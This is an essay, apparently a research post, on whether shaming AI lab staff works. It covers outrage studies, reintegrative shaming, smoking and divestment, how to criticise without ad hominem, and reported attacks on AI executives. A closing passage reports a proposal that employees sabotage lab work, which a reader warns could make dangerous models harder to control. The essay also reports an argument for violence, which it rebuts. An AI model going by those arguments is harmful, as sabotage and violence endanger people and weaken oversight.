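Field evidence weakly supports the experimental results. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% after Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The survey also showed a trend towards polarisation.

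### How approval trains the critic

Someone who condemns a lab on X will soon learn which of his posts people like. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and trained a program to recognise moral outrage in them. If a user's outraged posts received twice as many likes and shares as usual, he expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. People surrounded by political extremists also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics.

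Those people may have chosen to associate with angry people, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through posts from an imaginary network, then chose thirty times between sharing an outraged post and a neutral one. When most of the posts they had seen were outraged, the odds that they would first choose the outraged post were about five to one. They also learned to share more outrage when it earned them more likes. But the experimenters had given them an incentive to collect likes, so the effect may be weaker among people who post for other reasons.

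LessWrong readers also vote on comments and could train one another in the same way. If they upvote careful criticism, commenters should write more of it.

Other people's anger can also make an accusation spread. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that each word that is both moral and emotional, such as "shameful", raises a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. When Jason Burton and two colleagues reanalysed this effect in 2021, it didn't hold consistently across other collections of tweets, so the 20% isn't a reliable estimate. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* finds that people feel more punitive when they think others share their disapproval. It suggests that a small group of condemners could grow online until the punishment is out of proportion to the offence.

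Making people use their real names might not make them less aggressive, because people who think they are defending a moral rule have no reason to hide. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones.

The targets may also overestimate how angry their critics are. Brady, Luo and colleagues, in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a post, and asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the text. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. Hatfield-Dodds may be partly making this mistake about the labs' critics, though the study can't show whether he is.

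### What shame does to the people condemned

In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of shaming. In reintegrative shaming, people make it clear that an act was wrong while treating the offender as a decent person, and they take him back afterwards. In stigmatising shaming, they treat him as a bad person and shut him out. Braithwaite predicted that reintegrative shaming would reduce crime and that stigmatising shaming would often increase it, because outcasts befriend other outcasts.

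Under Miller's plan, critics would shun lab employees but take back those who left and spoke out. Braithwaite would want critics to respect the employees as people throughout.

The best-known test took place in Canberra between 1995 and 2000. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and their colleagues randomly sent offenders who had admitted their offence either to court or to a conference. At a conference, the offender met his victim, if there was one, along with people who cared about him, and they agreed on how he would make amends. Among about 100 young violent offenders, those sent to conferences later committed 38 fewer offences a year per 100 people than those sent to court. Among roughly 900 drink-drivers, those sent to conferences committed 6 more. For shoplifters and young thieves, conferences made no clear difference.

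Lab employees resemble drink-drivers more than they resemble violent offenders. Most of the drink-drivers had exposed strangers to danger without hurting anyone, so no victim attended their conferences to tell them what they had done. If that is why the conferences failed, a conversation with a worried friend may not change an engineer's mind either.

Strang and others pooled ten randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, with about 1,900 offenders, and found that the conferences modestly reduced reconvictions on average. But a conference differs from a court hearing in many ways, so the trials don't isolate the effect of giving offenders a way to regain acceptance.

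A study of tax avoidance is closer to the AI labs' situation. Kristina Murphy and Nathan Harris (2007) surveyed 652 Australians whom the tax office had pursued for joining avoidance schemes, many of whom had thought the schemes were legal. Those who felt officials had treated them in a reintegrative way were less likely to report evading tax two years later. This supports Braithwaite's theory, but people already inclined to obey may have been more likely to see the officials as fair, and tax evaders don't always admit evasion in surveys.

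Climate scientists are one of the few groups of specialists whose experience of public attacks researchers have studied. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024) reports that they describe the attacks as "relentless", cope with graveyard humour, and mostly think that their attackers are protecting money or an ideology. Such attacks give them no reason to change their minds, nor should they, since the evidence is on the scientists' side. Lab employees might react in the same way, but they would find it harder to attribute those motives to a former housemate who begs them to quit.

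Some evidence supports the worry that shame would drive out the most conscientious staff. Using surveys, laboratory experiments and labour-market data, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020) found that work people regard as immoral pays more, and that people who mind less about acting immorally are more willing to take it. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would object if managers ignored a safety warning. If stigma drives out 20 people, 16 of whom are among those 40, only 24 of the remaining 80 would object. Losing a fifth of its researchers may slow the lab down, but the share who would object falls from 40% to 30%.

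### Smoking

Smoking went from an ordinary habit to something many people find disgusting and selfish. The psychologist Paul Rozin called this kind of change moralization, in which a matter of taste becomes a matter of right and wrong. Campaigners who want to stigmatise AI can point out that smoking fell sharply over the same period, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to 30% in 1985 and between 11% and 12% in the early 2020s.

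The timing makes it hard to credit stigma with the whole fall in smoking. The Surgeon General's report linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. The idea that smokers harm the people around them gained official backing only in 1986, in another Surgeon General's report. By then, more than a third of the fall had happened, and smokers' fear for their own lungs is enough to explain much of it.

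Higher prices also reduced smoking. Governments raised tobacco taxes repeatedly, and economists usually find that in rich countries a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4%. Bans in offices and restaurants made smoking inconvenient. Stigma helped bring about some of these laws, since voters are more willing to tax and restrict something they disapprove of, and the laws then made smoking look more shameful. So we can't divide the fall in smoking neatly among these causes.

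The evidence on shaming smokers themselves is mixed. Rebecca Evans-Polce and colleagues (2015) reviewed 30 studies of smokers who had come to feel stigmatised. Some became more motivated to quit, while others resisted quitting, relapsed or avoided other people.

The best evidence that condemnation worked comes from "truth", an American campaign against tobacco companies. From 2000, it told teenagers that the companies were lying to them. In one of its advertisements, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside the headquarters of Philip Morris. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared places where the advertisements ran more and less often. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points. The campaign gave teenagers facts along with reasons to be angry,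 so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of anger.

These were potential customers, who could reject the companies by not buying cigarettes. Stigma appears to have had a different effect on the people who run such companies. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski (2018) found that chief executives of tobacco, alcohol and gambling firms earn more than comparable executives elsewhere, which they interpret as compensation for the stigma. Having to pay more to hire people would be a cost to AI companies, but they could probably afford it, since they already pay their best researchers enormous sums.

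### Fossil-fuel divestment

The campaign for fossil-fuel divestment, which spread through American universities from about 2011, asks institutions to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. It is a closer parallel to Miller's plan because it targets an industry rather than its customers. About 1,600 institutions have promised to divest at least partly. Their total assets are roughly $40 trillion, but the fossil-fuel shares they sold are a small part of that.

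Selling shares doesn't take money out of an oil company, because somebody else buys them. If enough investors refused to buy, the company could find it more expensive to raise new money, but Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021) estimated that the effect of such boycotts is too small to change what companies do. Atif Ansar and colleagues at Oxford argued in 2013 that the divestment campaign's main effect would come from stigma, which could scare off customers, suppliers and future employees and make strict laws more likely.

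That effect is hard to see in the results so far. The world burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than ever before. Coal declined in the United States, but largely because shale gas became cheap and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Shell has warned investors that divestment campaigns could hurt its share price, but that warning is weak evidence, as is the long list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

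Recruitment matters most for AI, and here too oil prices make it hard to isolate the effect of the fossil fuel divestment campaign. The number of Americans studying petroleum engineering fell steeply after 2014, when the campaign was growing. But the price of oil more than halved between mid-2014 and early 2016, and student numbers had also collapsed after oil prices crashed in the 1980s, before the campaign began.

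The campaign may have done more to change the debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 and found that as the radical idea of divestment spread, liberal policies that had seemed marginal, such as a carbon tax, became more prominent. This fits the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, although the divestment campaign's demands were radical and its tactics mostly peaceful. But other events in those years, including the negotiations that led to the Paris climate agreement, could also explain the change, and most American carbon-tax proposals still failed.

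### Anger at the AI industry

AI companies already face a lot of public hostility. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Gallup found that the share of Generation Z who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, according to *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (The New Republic, 2026). A chapter of *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) is titled "Americans don't like the people building AI".

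One critic of Miller's plan argued that when a small minority calls somebody evil, onlookers have to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad one, and usually side against the minority. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI but don't realise how many others agree with them. The polls support his claim that most people worry, but many of these people dislike AI because of jobs, electricity bills or data centres. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. People can oppose a data centre without fearing that superintelligence might kill them or thinking that the engineers who would use it are evil.

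Protesters' complaints also differ. Spider's Web's *Twórcy AI boją się o własne życie. Zbierają to, co zasiali* (2026) reports that in July 2026 protesters laid body bags outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco to object to technology companies' work for the American military. Their banner listed children who had died when the United States bombed a school in Iran. A survey taken before and after that protest would have been useful, but it would have measured opinion about military contracts more than about extinction.

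In April someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. The New Republic reports that he had written a manifesto about the existential threat from AI in which he advocated killing AI companies' chief executives. The Wall Street Journal has since described a sharp rise in threats against these companies' leaders, according to Spider's Web. We can't tell from one attack whether calling people evil makes violence more likely, since a calm estimate of the risk could also lead a disturbed person to violence. But critics who weigh the possible benefits of stigma should also consider the risk that it encourages attacks.

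### From strangers to friends

The experiments on bystanders and protest are a fairly good guide to how voters would react to a campaign against the labs, though most of them measured opinions minutes after people had read a short text. They are a poor guide to how lab staff would react. A machine-learning researcher can usually find another good job if she quits, which a petroleum engineer in a slump can't. She also has hundreds of colleagues who respect her work, so if her old friends drop her, she already has the kind of alternative social circle Braithwaite warned about. Unlike the offenders in Canberra, most lab employees don't admit to having done anything wrong.

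The friendships between critics and lab staff may make criticism more powerful. Braithwaite thought that shame works best when it comes from people whose good opinion we value. An engineer can more easily ignore a stranger on X who calls him a murderer than a friend who tells him she thinks his work is wrong. Ending the friendship might hurt him more than anything she could say, but she can do it only once, and afterwards he has less reason to care what she thinks. This argument is an inference from studies of other groups of people, and it could be wrong.

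Researchers could test this directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate nine statements about AI safety before and after they read something on the subject. A similar study could give lab employees one of two letters, one arguing that their work is wrong and the other making the same argument but adding that they are bad people for doing it. A month later, it could ask whether they had looked for another job. The study would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. That would be a large share of the researchers at the frontier labs, so in practice the study could detect only a much bigger effect.

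## How to make the charge without attacking the person

A letter that calls lab employees bad people adds an accusation that its writer usually can't prove. It also lets an employee who reads it defend his character instead of his work. Anyone who thinks the work is wrong does better to carefully separate criticism of the work from criticism of the people who do it.

### Kinds of personal attack

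An ad hominem argument is an attempt to rebut a claim by criticizing the person who makes it. In *Ad Hominem Arguments*, the philosopher Douglas Walton sorts such arguments into five kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Abusive | "He bullies his staff, so ignore his claim that nobody could verify a pause." |
| Circumstantial | "She says AI may kill us all, but she trains it for a living, so the danger can't be real." |
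| Bias | "He owns shares in the lab, so he must be wrong that a rival would build the same model." |
| You too (*tu quoque*) | "You call our work wrong, but you spent three years at a lab yourself." |
| Poisoning the well | "Never believe anything that a lab employee tells you about AI." |

According to Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, introductory logic books use "circumstantial ad hominem" for the charge that someone argues from self-interest or bias. Walton reserves the term for the charge that someone doesn't practise what they preach.

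In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child points out that she smokes. Her smoking doesn't weaken her evidence about diseased lungs, so the child would be wrong to dismiss it. But he may fairly ask whether she means what she says, and she may reply that she has tried to quit and that nicotine is addictive. An executive who wants the race to slow down while his own company speeds up owes people a similar explanation.

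Accusations of inconsistency also often compare unlike things. Walton discusses a hunter who, when a critic calls his sport barbaric, asks why she eats meat. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan answered in 1847 that the comparison would hold only if she became a butcher for fun. An engineer at an AI lab who tells a critic "you use chatbots too" makes the same mistake, since paying to use an existing model is very different from training a more advanced one.

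Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, suggests three questions to ask about any attack on character. Is there good evidence for it? Does character matter in this kind of discussion? Does the attacker conclude that the argument is worthless, or only that the speaker's word should count for less? Giving the speaker's word less weight is often reasonable. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, argues that doubting an opponent's good faith is not a fallacy as long as the doubter is ready to drop the doubt if the opponent gives a good answer.

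### When the person is a fair subject

A barrister may attack a witness's honesty because the jury has to take her word for what she saw. People in the AI dispute often have to rely on testimony too. In November 2025 a critic published a long indictment of Anthropic on LessWrong. An employee of the company replied that some of the critic's sources had lied about Anthropic before, and that he had a lot of private information that pointed the other way. He named nobody and shared none of the information, so readers could judge his reply only by how far they trusted him. It was therefore fair to consider where he worked and whether he had been reliable in the past. It was also fair for him to question the sources' honesty, and his charge would have been highly relevant if he had said whom he meant.

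Someone's record is also relevant when he makes a promise. If a chief executive says his company will stop training when a model fails a test, nobody can check this in advance, so the best evidence is whether he has kept similar promises.

Critics can also fairly ask whether executives are fit for their positions. A few executives may soon control systems that could overpower a government, so voters, investors and board members need to know whether they are honest and have good judgment. Their private lives and social manners are much less relevant. A critic can also question their judgment without calling them dishonest. One commenter on the indictment expected that, if the evidence about misalignment were ambiguous, Anthropic's leaders would be much more likely than he would to keep building stronger models. He said this was because they worried less than he did, and had nothing to do with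 their honesty.

The same commenter thought it was a mistake to ask whether one can trust "Anthropic", because the company consists of executives, staff, investors and trustees who influence different decisions. Another replied that a company makes decisions as a body and either does what it says or doesn't. Both are right about different questions. An applicant who wants to know whether the company will keep its safety policy can look at its record, but he can't learn from it whether his future manager is honest.

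### What a salary shows

A salary is a reason to check what somebody says. It is not a reason to believe the opposite, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a lab has tested a new safeguard, and at first you think it equally likely to work or fail. An independent tester would report success 95% of the time if the safeguard worked and 10% of the time if it didn't. If she reports success, the chance that it works rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. A tester who owns shares in the lab would also report success 95% of the time if the safeguard worked, but 60% of the time if it didn't. If he reports success, the chance rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%.

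His shares make his word much weaker evidence, but 61% is still higher than the 50% you started with. If he reports that the safeguard failed, the chance that it did is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%, nearly as high as if the independent tester had said so. A critic who ignores everyone on a lab's payroll will therefore miss some of the best evidence against the labs.

These sums apply only to reports that we have to take on trust, not to arguments that anyone can check.

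### Seven steps

A critic who wants to make a serious moral charge can go through these steps before posting it.

1. Name the act. "Anthropic is reckless" is a verdict, while "Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026" describes something it did.
2. Cite the evidence. Separate what you saw from what somebody told you and what you worked out for yourself.
3. State the standard that the act broke, and say whether you hold your allies to it.
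4. List the innocent explanations, and say why they don't satisfy you.
5. Say what would change your verdict.
6. Ask for a reply, and if you made a mistake, correct it where the same readers will see it.
7. Choose a place where the charge won't derail a discussion of something else.

Critics will probably find the third step most uncomfortable. Labs keep secrets from the public, and so have some of their opponents. The commenter who wrote about misalignment had agreed, at 23, to do secret work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that now campaigns against superintelligence. He knew it might harm his judgment but thought the risk was worth taking. A critic who condemns secrecy at the labs must either condemn the nonprofit's secrecy too or explain the difference. The critic might say that a small nonprofit's secrets endanger fewer people, which is a good answer if true.

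For the fourth step, it helps to consider how large organisations go wrong without anybody intending it. Leaders may have sincere but biased beliefs, or report events in a flattering way without noticing. A junior manager may act without supervision, and people forget things. These explanations affect whether "lied" is the right word, but they don't make the act harmless.

### An angry comment, rewritten

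Imagine a forum discussion about a new way to read a model's reasoning. Someone asks an engineer who trains models at a frontier lab why she doesn't quit. She answers that a rival would have the same model within six months. Elsewhere she has put the risk of extinction at 10%. A father replies, "You only say that because they pay you, and you are helping to kill my children."

The first half of his comment is an attack of the bias kind. He can't know why she says it, and even if he has guessed right, her motive tells him nothing about how far the rival has got. The second half is a moral charge, and it may be justified. But "kill" treats a 10% danger as a certainty, and it may suggest that she wants the children dead. He could write this instead:

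> You train models for a company that is racing to build superintelligence, and in March you wrote that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. That includes my children, and nobody asked them or me. I think it is gravely wrong to help put them in that danger, and I have said the same to a friend who works at another lab. You say that a rival would have the same model within six months. Your employer pays you, so I won't take that on trust. Which rival would have it, and how do you know? Perhaps you have seen something you can't publish, or your own work makes the models safer. If you can show me that my children are no worse off because of what you do, I will take this back in public. If you can't, you should stop. I started a separate thread because yours was about something else, and I would like an answer.

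This criticism of her conduct is no milder. He calls it gravely wrong and tells her to stop, which he hadn't done before. He still mentions her pay, but only as a reason to ask for evidence. Because she is one of thousands of people in the race, he says only that she helps and doesn't blame her for the whole 10%.

The new version is harder to dismiss. She could have answered the first comment by saying truthfully that she would work for half the money, but to answer this one she has to talk about the rival or her work.

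He doesn't call her greedy or callous, because he has no evidence that she is. If she had written that she didn't mind the danger as long as she could afford a nice house, he could quote her and call that selfish. The method allows judgments of character when the evidence supports them.

Few people will write a comment this long in the middle of an argument. A shorter version keeps most of the important points: "You put the risk to my children at 10%, and you are helping to create it. That is gravely wrong. How do you know a rival would do the same?"

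### The indictment of Anthropic

The long LessWrong post is a good test of these steps because it made serious accusations and many people answered it. It collected evidence that Anthropic's leaders had misled people, and concluded that the company was untrustworthy. The critic who wanted fewer and better-proved claims asked what "untrustworthy" meant, and whether he was supposed to compare Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general, or with people in general.

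He also had trouble telling evidence from inference. For instance, the post claimed that Anthropic was by now basically as focused on selling products as its competitor. One could test this by comparing the staff, computing power and executive time each company devotes to products, but readers couldn't tell whether the writer had done so or had only noticed that both companies sell things.

Another reader pointed out that the post presented one line as a quotation from an Anthropic employee when it was someone else's recollection of what an employee had said in private. The writer checked with the person who had recalled it, deleted the line and apologised. He handled the correction well, but checking before publication would have prevented a mistake that the company's defenders could use to discredit the rest of the post.

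The post accused one of Anthropic's founders of pressing a congressman to override state laws on AI. A third reader asked whether the congressman might already have been planning this, in which case the founder could have been responding to his plans rather than prompting them. Nobody in the discussion settled the point, which makes the accusation hard to assess.

The writer had a reasonable answer to the demand for fewer claims. He wanted Anthropic's employees to look at many incidents together, because an insider can find an explanation for each one separately. If ten independent incidents each have a 70% chance of being innocent, the chance that all ten are innocent is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. But the incidents may not be independent, since one honest change of strategy by the leaders could explain several broken expectations. A hostile writer searching through hundreds of decisions can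 also probably find ten that look bad at any company. A long list can still be strong evidence if its writer says how he chose the items and which of them he can prove.

The critic who asked for higher standards didn't fully meet them himself. He remarked that the writer and another person whose criticisms he disliked were both Russian, and wondered whether people from Russia learn to assume bad faith in anyone powerful. The writer was right to object, because his origins couldn't show that any of his accusations was false. But the writer also turned the critic's words back on him, almost sentence by sentence, to show how unfair they were. Somebody pointed out that this defeats itself, because if such criticism is unreasonable, the writer shouldn't have used it either.

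The critic admitted that his comment fell short in some ways, but said he expects more of a prominent post with a strong accusation in its title than of a comment whose author starts by saying he is confused. That seems sensible, because a false accusation can do more damage when more people read and act on it.

The discussion was most useful where people separated the charges. One reader picked out three claims about Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047, the Californian bill. A defender of the company called the first complicated and the other two false. He explained only the first answer, saying that Anthropic had tried to turn a strong bill that couldn't pass into a weaker one that could. Readers could then ask how anyone had known that the strong bill couldn't pass, a more precise question than they could have asked about the word "untrustworthy".

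### Whether civility protects the powerful

Many critics distrust advice like this. A lab has lawyers, a press office and all the relevant documents, while a critic may have only a few hours and some screenshots. If critics have to prove everything and speak politely, the lab will often escape criticism it deserves. People with power can also call any accusation rude to avoid answering it.

A critic using this method has to be accurate but need not be polite. In another LessWrong dispute, a commenter told the writer of a post attacking several organisations that he could have attacked Greenpeace twice as hard if he had backed up his claims. The commenter thought that stricter standards probably make a community's criticism more effective. He was probably right, because readers who know that a forum tolerates careless accusations have little reason to believe the next one. A company with a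 good press office will also answer a critic's weakest claim and ignore the strongest, so the critic is better off leaving the weak one out.

The writer he was answering called this a selective demand for rigour, which would make people sound better than they are. This is a real danger. Suppose a company does ten admirable things and ten shameful ones, and outsiders can prove only four of the shameful ones. If only critics must prove what they say, readers will hear about ten good deeds and four bad ones. The remedy is to hold people who praise the company to the same standard of evidence.

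That writer preferred rules about courtesy to rules about sources. He wanted people to be quicker to treat others as enemies, but to stay cordial and professional with them. Rules about sources seem more important. A false accusation does more harm when it is made courteously than when it is made in a rage, because more people will believe it.

Careful criticism still takes more work, as the critic of the Anthropic post acknowledged, but the critic and his target can share that work more fairly. When a company holds the only records, a critic can say what he suspects, explain why, and ask the company to publish them. If it refuses without a good reason, he can count that against it. He can give it a few days to reply before he publishes, but he needn't wait for its permission. He can also be much blunter with a chief executive than with a junior engineer, because the executive has more influence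 over the company's conduct and a staff to help him answer.

Some critics argue that a company that endangers humanity must meet a much higher standard than ordinary debate requires. One person wary of this argument pointed out that Anthropic could say the same to its critics. If Anthropic believes its work makes extinction less likely, it could argue that anyone who obstructs it is also endangering humanity and should be just as careful. The two cases aren't quite equal, because the company is building the dangerous technology and its critics are only talking about it. But both sides think the stakes are enormous, which is a reason for both to get their facts right.

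Following the steps won't always get an answer. Employees may have signed agreements that stop them from replying, or may be tired of arguing, so a critic shouldn't treat their silence as a confession. Some executives will ignore even a fair question. The critic then has to take the case to people who can compel an answer, such as regulators and courts.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. Five months later, on 10 April 2026, someone firebombed Sam Altman's home, but nobody was hurt. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, the suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly smashed the glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. Prosecutors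 say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

Two days after the attack, somebody reportedly fired a shot from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two people, but IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) found no confirmed link between the incidents. On 15 April, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he had come to warn someone. This ended without violence or an arrest, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). The report also describes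 a job applicant who allegedly threatened that month to skin the children of Anthropic's employees.

Groups that oppose the race condemned the attack on Altman's home. Fox LA reports that they included PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the Future of Life Institute. Stop AI said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever", according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. The suspect had belonged to PauseAI's online chat group, where he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act". The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him the group would ban anyone who called for violence, and that PauseAI has since removed him.

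Altman wrote after the attack that fear of AI was justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He connected the attack with a critical profile of him that had just appeared. The connection seems doubtful, because the suspect had been publishing essays since January, including one about human extinction. Companies could easily use an attack like this to discredit honest reporting, and critics are right to resist that. Critics should still avoid making anyone easier to attack, and they can make a moral argument about a lab without using an employee's home address or a photograph of his children.

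Some people think critics who reject violence can't really believe their own warnings. One commenter on LessWrong argued that if doom is nearly certain, anything that prevents or delays it has positive expected value, so refusing even to discuss violence is inconsistent. Someone replied that people are very bad at predicting what will happen when they break a basic rule, and that the environmentalists who fought nuclear power probably made climate change worse.

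That reply is right, and there are other arguments against violence. Killing an executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its rivals. It would probably frighten away moderate supporters and make governments more sympathetic to the labs. The same reasoning would also justify violence by the other side. Someone who believes that superintelligence would end most deaths could calculate that each year of delay leads to 62 million deaths, and decide to attack people who campaign for a pause. Each attacker would be sure his own calculation was correct, and nobody should accept a rule that permits both attacks.

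Violence also contradicts one of the best arguments against the race. In his essay, the suspect complained that "a few insecure men at the top" had made a decision for everybody. If it is wrong for executives to gamble with other people's lives because they trust their own judgment, it is also wrong for a man with a firebomb, who answers to even fewer people. Governments may use force to stop a company that breaks the law, but courts can correct their mistakes.

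Sabotage is less serious than violence, but it raises a similar problem. In 2026 a LessWrong post urged OpenAI employees who had lost faith in the company to stay and stop doing good work. One reader who had protested outside OpenAI called this dishonourable, because people who object can leave. Another thought that an employee could decently refuse to do more than her contract required, but that hiding flaws in the company's code was different. At an AI lab, such flaws could also make a dangerous model harder to control.

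A critic who tells people that their children are in danger should also tell them what they can do about it, such as writing to a legislator, joining a lawful protest or asking a friend at a lab to reconsider. A frightened reader who hears only that somebody is killing his family may resort to violence.
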